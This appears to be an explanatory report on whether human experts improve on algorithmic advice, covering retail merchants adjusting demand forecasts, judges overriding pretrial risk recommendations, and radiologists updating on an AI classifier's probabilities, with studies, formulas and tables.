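The appendix also contains a test for whether adjustments carry enough information to be worth making. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and η the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after adjustment is:

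var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The second term, var(η), is the noise that any adjustment adds. The third, 2cov(ε, η), is negative when merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower those that are too high. Adjustment reduces the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). A merchant can therefore have private information, move forecasts in the right direction more than half the time, and still make them less accurate overall.

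In this company, the merchants' adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the algorithm's error of −2,065. Any covariance below −1,181 would have reduced the variance of the forecast error, which fell by 1,768. Any company that keeps the algorithm's original forecasts, the adjusted forecasts and the eventual sales can run the same calculation, although unmet demand can complicate it because sales figures don't show how much more a shop could have sold after running out of stock.

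Adjustments increased profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but the improvement in accuracy was not detectably different. Kesavan and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't treat forecast accuracy as an end in itself. The best-weight formula is limited because it is based only on accuracy, so an error of ten units counts equally whether the product earns a few cents or hundreds of dollars.

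Most of the profit gain from merchants' adjustments came from high-margin products. When Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten equal groups by gross margin, the top group accounted for 66% of the total gain and the top two for 97%. In three of the lower groups, merchants' adjustments reduced profits. By this estimate, letting merchants adjust only the top three groups and automating the rest would have produced about 107% of the gain from letting them adjust everything, with less than a third of the work. The 107% figure is probably too high, because it uses the same data to choose the groups and to measure the gain. A retailer could check it by setting the cutoff on one year's products and measuring profits on the next year's.

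## Judges who can override a pretrial release recommendation

Whether judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them is much harder to measure than whether merchants improve on a sales forecast, because a court that keeps someone in jail before trial never finds out what that person would have done if released. A retailer eventually finds out how much of each product it sold, even if a merchant changed the forecast.

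In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until trial. The judge can release the defendant with or without conditions such as regular check-ins, set money bail (a sum the defendant must pay to get out), or order detention. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Researchers call either outcome pretrial misconduct.

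*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's algorithm is a simple points system based on facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new arrests. It recommends detaining defendants who score 6 for new arrests, about 16% of the total, and releasing the rest, usually with check-ins.

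The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and some facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and a court officer's concerns. Judges usually decide from this report, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes. They can override the recommendation for any reason, and they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Angelova and colleagues count defendants who can't pay their bail as detained, so some of these overrides may come from a judge's wrong estimate of what a defendant could afford.

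### The selective labels problem

The break-even condition depends on how often people override right and wrong recommendations. Court records show whether a released defendant committed misconduct, but they can't show whether a detained defendant would have if released. The judge's decision therefore determines which cases have a known outcome, which is called the selective labels problem.

Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score can overrate an algorithm. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and 20 of them would commit misconduct if released. A judge detains 20 people, including 10 of those who would commit misconduct. Of the 80 people released, 10 commit misconduct, which is 12.5%. Applying that rate to the detained group suggests that an algorithm that released all 100 would also have a misconduct rate of 12.5%, when the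 true figure is 20%. The error grows as judges get better at spotting risks that the score misses.

An influential 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and co-authors compared judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning model. To make the comparison, the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, explains their method. The court assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the researchers could use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate what those jailed by stricter judges would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

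In simulations, the model could reduce crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. These results compare judges with the model alone, so they don't show whether judges who can override a recommendation do better than the recommendation alone.

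### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues address that question, and they also have to account for leniency. A judge who releases 95% of defendants will usually see more misconduct than one who releases 70%, even if both are equally good at judging risk. They therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is:

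ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. ΔM is zero if a judge ranks defendants as the algorithm does and overrides it only because the judge prefers to release more people. If ΔM is positive, the judge is worse than the algorithm at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

The difficulty is in the second term, because judges detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. Here the researchers rely on the court's schedule. It operates around the clock with judges on rotating shifts, so among defendants arrested at about the same time, it is close to random which judge handles which case. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants. The estimate has three steps:

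1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score. For each judge, plot the share released against the misconduct rate among those released. A judge who released the whole group would have no missing outcomes, so that judge's misconduct rate would be the true average for the group. The researchers fit a straight line through the 62 judges and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.
2. Repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%.
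3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, and correct for chance variation when estimating how many judges do better or worse.

The line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants together and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm recommends releasing. The method depends on extending the line correctly. A more cautious version extends it only as far as the most lenient judge and makes best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone else. Under this version, at least 87% of judges still do worse than the algorithm. Without random assignment, best-case and worst-case assumptions alone would have put that share anywhere between 0% and 98%.

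### Most judges do worse and a few do better

In a 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points, and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of defendants at random. That estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* also reports the split between 90% and 10%, and that most judges' overrides are no better than random.

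The overall numbers also suggest that experienced judges did worse than chance at choosing whom to detain. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or about 13.2 people for every 100 defendants. If the judges had released all 100, an estimated 14.7 would have committed misconduct. The 17 people they detained would therefore have added only about 1.5 cases, a rate of roughly 9%, which makes them safer on average than the people released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one point in the 14.7 changes it by about six points. Releasing everyone would also have led to slightly more misconduct in total, even though the rate would have been lower.

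Luck explains only part of the differences between judges. Those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. Replacing the points system with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs reduced misconduct by another 0.4 points and raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to 95%. The break-even condition predicts this result when the algorithm improves and people don't.

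All of these judges had the algorithm's recommendation, so the study can't show whether having it improved their decisions.

### What the best judges do differently

To compare good and bad overrides, Angelova and colleagues put judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm in a low-skill group and all other judges in a high-skill group. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm in the low-skill group and 1.5 points lower in the high-skill group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores, and gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses.

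The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. Both groups' predicted decisions were about equally good, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. But the high-skill judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' were worse. The gap between real and predicted decisions presumably comes from private information, which the high-skill judges used to improve their decisions and the low-skill judges used badly.

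The reports show some of the mistakes low-skill judges made. These judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or about whom the court officer had noted a concern, both of which predict misconduct.

Judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a judge's first case involving a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The drop was 5.6 points among low-skill judges, while high-skill judges showed no detectable change. The overall drop was almost entirely among non-white defendants, and misconduct among those released did not detectably change.

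Low-skill judges set money bail more often, which requires guessing what a defendant can afford. High-skill judges more often required supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. If those conditions prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from choosing better conditions rather than predicting risk better.

Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race, than the others did. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill, though former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group. These patterns are only suggestive with so few judges, but they fit the idea that overriding helps when someone has relevant private information and can distinguish it from striking but irrelevant details.

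### Judges who may have other aims

A judge might knowingly release a riskier defendant who has children at home or would otherwise lose a job. In this comparison, that judge would look bad at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the court explicitly tells them so. They accept that judges may have other aims anyway. Such judges would still fail in their legal duty, but not necessarily because they misjudged risk.

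The researchers also test whether particular aims could explain the results:

- Judges might tolerate missed court dates in order to prevent more serious crimes. But the results are similar for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent crimes separately. When the researchers weight each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges do worse than the algorithm.
- Judges might give up some accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. About a third of them do produce smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same underlying risk. But the judges who are more accurate also tend to be fairer.
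- Judges might favour certain groups of defendants. Yet when the researchers divide defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges do worse than the algorithm within every group.

The last test would catch a judge who was lenient toward young people, for example, but might miss one who was lenient toward parents. Rambachan reanalyzed Kleinberg and co-authors' data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he found that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Using an algorithm only where those mistakes occurred improved on the judges' decisions, but whether to use it for every decision depended on how much society values release compared with preventing misconduct.

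The legal reply also doesn't apply to sentencing, where judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk.

### A recommendation without a new score

Courts often introduce risk scores, which estimate how dangerous someone may be, at the same time as recommendations about what the judge should do. This makes their effects hard to separate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found an exception in Kentucky, using about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013.

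Kentucky judges could already hear in a short phone call whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while the score stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only 32% without money bail. The legislature could have used the same scores to recommend release for far fewer people.

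The recommendation affected judges' decisions even though they already knew the risk level, so it must have done more than inform them about risk. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones, an increase of about half from their starting rate of 31%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase could come from judges who had ignored it before. Albright estimates how much by comparing defendants on either side of two cutoffs. At one of them, a score of 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. After the law, defendants just below this cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points, so it grew by 6.2.

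At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there grew only from about 8 to 10 points, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. If the same is true at the higher cutoff, wider use of the labels could explain up to about 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The remaining effect of the recommendation is a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for defendants near that cutoff, where judges had been lenient in about 16% of cases.

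Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to know that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them also rose by about 15 points.

### When overriding makes a mistake costlier

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but nobody can tell when a detained defendant would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to be harsh. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law, some of the blame for a lenient decision that went wrong could fall on the legislature.

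McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a similar effect. Let d be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved, and m the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. A judge who wants to minimise the expected cost should release a defendant if the probability of misconduct is no more than:

d / (d + m)

Now suppose that the judge pays an extra personal cost, k, if a release goes wrong after the algorithm recommended detention. The cost might be bad publicity, an investigation or a lost election. The highest risk at which the judge will release someone falls to:

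d / (d + m + k)

If needless detention counts as a loss of 1 and misconduct as a loss of 4, the judge should release anyone whose risk of misconduct is 20% or less. If misconduct counts as an extra loss of 4 when the judge has overridden a recommendation to detain, the limit falls to about 11%. Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining a man, but the judge has private information that lowers his estimated risk to 15%. The judge would release him if there were no recommendation, but now detains him despite that information.

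The 15% already reflects whatever the judge learned from the recommendation. The judge would follow the algorithm even while believing it was wrong in this case, so the problem isn't too much trust, and better information about the algorithm's accuracy wouldn't solve it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending detention less often when judges have a lot to lose by going against it, or giving no recommendation when the algorithm is least certain.

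In their model, the extra penalty makes decisions worse because the judge and the algorithm's designer otherwise want the same thing. In Albright's account, judges are already under pressure to be harsh, so a recommendation to release can relieve some of that pressure and may improve decisions, while a recommendation to detain would add to the pressure.

Elections provide some evidence that judges weigh the personal consequences of their decisions. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

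The Kentucky results are strong evidence that the recommendation did more than give judges information. It may have worked by shifting blame, but the evidence for that is weaker because judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or avoid having to give a reason.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The most direct way to test whether a recommendation helps judges is to provide it in randomly chosen cases and compare the results with those of other cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula converts the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond,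 which allows release without payment.

The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case, so they could also see how often the judge's decision matched it when the judge had not seen it.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
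| Judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% |

The judge followed the PSA in about three quarters of cases, but would have made the same decision in most of them without it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. When shown the PSA, the judge overrode 48% of the harsher recommendations and 11% of the more lenient ones, close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city.

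Randomisation also provides a way around the selective labels problem. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who commits misconduct, which the court can see, and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved, which it can't. The number of unnecessary cash bail decisions equals the number of defendants who would behave if released, minus the number whom the judge released and who did behave. Nobody knows the first number, but random assignment makes it the same on average whether or not the judge saw the PSA. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's:

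change in error rate = change in share released who misbehaved − change in share released who behaved

This shows whether the PSA changed the judge's error rate, even though the rate is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, either overall or by race or sex. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, found suggestive evidence that the PSA led to fewer unnecessarily harsh decisions for women and to stricter decisions for men with high risk scores.

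The trial never applied the PSA's recommendations automatically, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well they would have done alone. Even so, always following them would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and their overall error rate for violent crime was significantly higher. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

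This result may not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies make different comparisons. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge set it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent crime on record, so a rule that sets cash bail more often will almost inevitably set it unnecessarily more often. Angelova and colleagues removed this kind of difference by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The PSA might rank defendants by risk better than the judge and still give worse recommendations if the formula that turns its scores into recommendations is too strict.

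## Radiologists who see an AI's probabilities

Radiology is a good place to study how experts combine an AI's evidence with their own, because a radiologist can read the same chest X-ray with and without the AI's opinion, and a panel of specialists can judge both answers. Courts can't make a similar comparison for jailed defendants, since they never learn how those defendants would have behaved if released. Radiology also uses AI more than any other specialty. As of early 2026, it accounted for about three-quarters of some 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*.

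*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 227 professional radiologists. The paper first circulated in 2023 and was revised in August 2026. The radiologists used CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019, so its accuracy is of little use for judging what AI can do now. Their reactions to it are still good evidence about how experts update their beliefs.

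### One X-ray and four sets of information

The radiologists assessed X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible finding, they used a slider to give the probability that it was present, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew that CheXpert used only the image and did not have the history.

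The main analysis covers two broad findings. One is airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs that could be fluid, pus or blood. The other is an abnormality of the heart or the middle of the chest.

Agarwal and colleagues used three designs, because each has a weakness that the others help to cover.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once each, 15 with each set of information | No patient has both an aided and an unaided answer from the same person |
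| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients with all four sets, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a patient |
| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI and then with it | A second look could change the answer by itself |

Memory doesn't seem to have mattered much in the second design. Radiologists moved toward the AI's number when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

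Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai. The panel saw the X-ray and the history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

One measure of performance, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that made the best use of both the AI's probability and the radiologist's unaided one scored 0.88, so combining them could improve on the AI alone.

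Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by about 18%. But their average error, measured as the distance between their probability and the panel's yes-or-no verdict, hardly changed. It was 0.226 without the AI or the history, and the AI increased it by 0.003, well within the margin of error. Reading with the AI also took about 4% longer. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

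The average is flat because gains and losses cancel out. The AI's predictions helped when they were close to zero, meaning the finding was almost certainly absent, and did harm when they were in the uncertain middle range. The pattern was similar when cases were sorted by the radiologists' unaided estimates. Seeing the AI's probabilities helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the performance of those who were already confident that a finding was absent. About 48% of the radiologists improved on average.

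Someone who uses information correctly can't do worse on average by having more of it, because they can ignore whatever isn't useful. Since seeing the AI's predictions caused harm, the radiologists must have made some kind of mistake in using them.

The clinical history did help, reducing average error by 4%. That result is less certain because the panel that set the standard had also read the history. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the consensus of participants who had seen only the X-ray, the history no longer helped. The AI's rank also depends on the standard, falling from the 78th percentile to the 43rd when the standard is the consensus of the other participants who had the history. The finding that the AI's assistance did not help is more robust. Across the alternative standards, its effect on average error ranged from a reduction of 0.006 to an increase of 0.019.

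### The updating equation

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake by comparing the radiologists with someone who combines the two sources perfectly. The comparison is easiest to make in odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Evidence with a ratio of 3 raises odds of 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%.

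Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and a weight on each term allows for mistakes:

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds without the AI)

The left-hand side is what the radiologist believes after seeing the AI's number. The middle term is the evidence in the AI's prediction, and b is the weight the radiologist gives it. The last term is what the radiologist believed from their own evidence, and d is the weight they keep on it. Correct updating has b = d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues use "automation neglect" for cases where b is smaller than d, meaning the radiologist underweights the AI relative to their own evidence, and "automation bias" for cases where b is larger than d.

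A radiologist can also get the likelihood ratio itself wrong. The correct ratio depends on what the radiologist already knows. If the AI gives a high probability because of a shadow that the radiologist has also noticed, its prediction adds much less information than it would for someone who hadn't looked at the X-ray. Correlation neglect (which the paper calls signal dependence neglect) means using the ratio that would be right for someone who hadn't looked.

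### Why underweighting is harmless and double-counting isn't

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 40% and recommends follow-up above 50%. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own, but it could add much less to the radiologist's reading if both rely on largely the same evidence.

The table compares two radiologists who both give the AI half the weight they should (b = 0.5, d = 1), which means they take the square root of the ratio. One starts from the correct ratio, and the other always starts from 3.

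| Correct ratio, given what the radiologist knows | Correct probability | Underweights only | Underweights and double-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (all new evidence) | 67% | 54% | 54% |
| 1.2 (mostly shared evidence) | 44% | 42% | 54% |
| 0.75 (evidence against disease) | 33% | 37% | 54% |

Assistance never makes decisions worse for the radiologist who only underweights, because they always end up between 40% and the correct probability. They may not move far enough to cross 50%, and so miss a patient whom the AI could have helped them find, but they would have missed that patient without the AI too. If they do cross 50%, the correct probability is also above 50%.

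The radiologist who double-counts recommends follow-up in all three cases, though only the first patient should get it. Without the AI, the radiologist would have made the right decision about the other two.

In the last row, a prediction that normally suggests disease counts against it. This can easily happen. The panel found the two main findings in about 15% of cases, so an AI probability of 30% looks like evidence for disease. But a radiologist who has already seen a worrying shadow should perhaps have expected a higher number if the disease were really there, so for them 30% is mildly reassuring.

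Agarwal and colleagues prove both points in general, but underweighting is guaranteed to be harmless only if d is exactly 1. If d is lower, seeing the AI's number also makes radiologists less sure of their own evidence, which can lead them to the wrong decision in a borderline case.

### What the radiologists did

The second and third designs include 11,420 pairs of answers, each pair from the same radiologist about the same patient, with and without the AI's help. The researchers estimated what the AI's probabilities added by training a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from those probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. They then fitted three versions of the updating equation. In one, radiologists ignore the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. In the other two, they account for it, either for each finding separately or across all of a patient's findings.

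The version with correlation neglect fitted best by a wide margin, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. With b at 0.26, an AI prediction that appears to justify multiplying the odds by 10 leads radiologists to multiply them by only about 1.8. So the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and also counted some of it twice.

These mistakes partly offset each other. In the last two rows of the table, a radiologist who gave the AI full weight while still double-counting would have reached 67% instead of 54%. Simply persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their decisions worse.

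The same analysis shows where the gains and losses came from. It sorts assessments by comparing how informative the AI's probability appears on its own with how much information it actually adds.

| Apparent evidence compared with real evidence | Share of assessments | Effect of the AI on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, and no stronger than the real evidence | 25% | −0.095 |
| Same direction, but stronger than the real evidence | 52% | +0.032 |
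| Opposite direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three effects add up to an increase of about 0.002. The AI helped a lot in a quarter of assessments and did smaller amounts of harm in the rest.

It's harder to be sure that correlation neglect is the explanation. The researchers ruled out one alternative, that radiologists only ever raise their estimates because they fear liability. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. But the researchers didn't include simple averaging among the models they compared, and it seems to be common among sales forecasters and might produce some of the same pattern. They also hadn't pre-registered the model comparison.

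The evidence for underweighting is weaker still. Some radiologists state probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided estimates for this, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. By those figures, radiologists gave the AI's evidence and their own almost the same weight. The version with correlation neglect still fitted best.

### Who should read which X-ray

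If radiologists use the AI's predictions badly, a hospital might do better to show them less often. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to work out whether it was best to assign the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. Their calculation used the radiologists' performance in the experiment and a cost of $10 for each case a radiologist reads. They inferred how much weight to give false alarms from the radiologists' own follow-up decisions, which typically implied that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding.

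For airspace opacity, the best way to divide cases between the AI and radiologists depends on the dollar cost of a missed finding. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should handle almost every case. As the cost rises, the share of cases that justify a radiologist's time rises to about 51%. Most of those cases should go to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction.

Showing radiologists the AI's prediction was rarely the best option, however confident the AI was. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its predictions improved the radiologists' estimates, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing its prediction made them worse. Assigning cases to minimise errors results in fewer errors than unaided radiologists make, and saves $4.90 of the $10 reading cost per case.

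If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the best assignment would use assistance much more often once a missed finding cost more than $100. Some automation would remain even at $10,000, because in about 21% of cases the radiologist would only confirm the AI's decision.

A hospital would struggle to copy this assignment directly, because it deals with one finding at a time and a real report covers many. If the AI rules out airspace opacity but a radiologist still has to look for a broken rib, the hospital saves little time. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew they were seeing only the cases that were difficult for the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky have since developed a way to decide, without relying on the updating equation, when to show advice.

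### When overlap makes advice harmful

The radiology experiment measures one AI and one group of experts, but the model by Amin and colleagues applies more widely. It takes the value of the AI's extra information and subtracts a penalty for using advice badly. For squared error and some other common measures of loss, the penalty is the average distance between the perfect decision and the human's actual decision.

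How much an AI adds to a doctor's own judgment can differ greatly from how useful it is alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A positive result from either means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, two positive results raise the chance to 83.1%. By contrast, an AI that summarises an X-ray the doctor has already read can be very accurate and still add almost nothing.

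To study overlap, they treat the world as a large collection of small clues about an unknown quantity. The human sees some of the clues and the AI sees others. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human also has. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand (one divided by the variance), and let τ_H and τ_A be the precision of the human's and the AI's evidence. A human who treats the AI's evidence as independent has an expected squared error of:

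1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the human would make if the AI's evidence were independent. The second is the error added by overlap, both because some information is duplicated and because the human fails to allow for it.

The table uses this formula with τ₀ = τ_H = 1. The human alone has an error of 0.500 throughout.

| Precision of the AI's evidence | AI alone | Assisted human, 30% overlap | Assisted human, 60% overlap | Assisted human, 80% overlap |
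|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.479 | 0.504 | 0.521 |
| 0.80 | 0.556 | 0.418 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 1.25 | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.450 | 0.497 |

At 30% overlap, the assisted human does best in every row, though the AI alone would do better above a precision of about 2.2. At 60% overlap, the weak AI makes the human slightly worse, the middling AI helps the human do better than either would alone, and the strong AI does best by itself. At 80% overlap, the assisted human does not do best in any row.

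If less than half of the AI's evidence is redundant, even a weak AI improves the human's decisions. If more than half is redundant, the AI helps only when its precision is above (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Complementarity becomes impossible when the overlap exceeds ½ + τ_H/[2(τ₀ + τ_H)], which is 75% in this example.

If the human accounted for the overlap correctly, assistance would always help and the AI alone would never do best. In this model, the only reason to replace people with AI is that they make mistakes in using it. Better training or interfaces that separate new evidence from shared evidence would make assistance worthwhile in more cases. Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

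In their model, overlap is a stable feature of a field, because when an AI draws more clues from the same pool, the ratio of new to redundant clues stays about the same. A new kind of data would change the overlap. If a chest X-ray system also used the patient's history, for example, it would probably become more accurate, but more of its evidence would duplicate the radiologist's, so its advice could become less useful.

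The model assumes that a person gives the AI's prediction full weight. The radiologists in the experiment gave it less, so the model's exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to them. A person who underweights the AI is harmed less by double-counting but also gains less from any new information it provides.

### Whether experience helps

The radiologists in the experiment had only a short introduction to CheXpert. With years of practice, they might learn when its predictions add something.

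*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists with years of practice, in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The tool gave a yes-or-no result and moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year, but only 12% in the second. They disagreed with 2–3% of its negative results throughout.

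The falling override rate looks like radiologists overcoming their neglect of the AI, but it could also be growing over-reliance. They may have spoiled fewer of the AI's correct results, caught fewer of its wrong ones, or both. Follow-up scans don't settle the question. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

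Patient mortality stayed roughly the same after the tool arrived, while the number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled. The study is descriptive, so the AI did not necessarily cause either result. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them.

Some of these differences may come from how well radiologists know their own limits. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the 227 radiologists from the CheXpert experiment, using 15 findings instead of two and counting any probability above 50% as a diagnosis. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. This result is more favourable than the main analysis, but the gain is only about half a point. Part of that gain could come from the third design, where radiologists always saw the AI on their second look.

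Martin found that better calibrated radiologists, whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy, gained more than others who were equally accurate, and that less accurate radiologists gained more than others who were equally well calibrated. Being one standard deviation better calibrated went with an extra gain of about 0.49 percentage points, about as large as the average gain. These are correlations, so they don't show that calibration training would work, but they fit the idea that using advice well requires knowing when your own judgment is unreliable.

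### Separate roles or continued assistance

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should mostly do different work instead of reading the same scans together. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

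They propose three arrangements:

- **AI first:** the AI prepares the case, for instance by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

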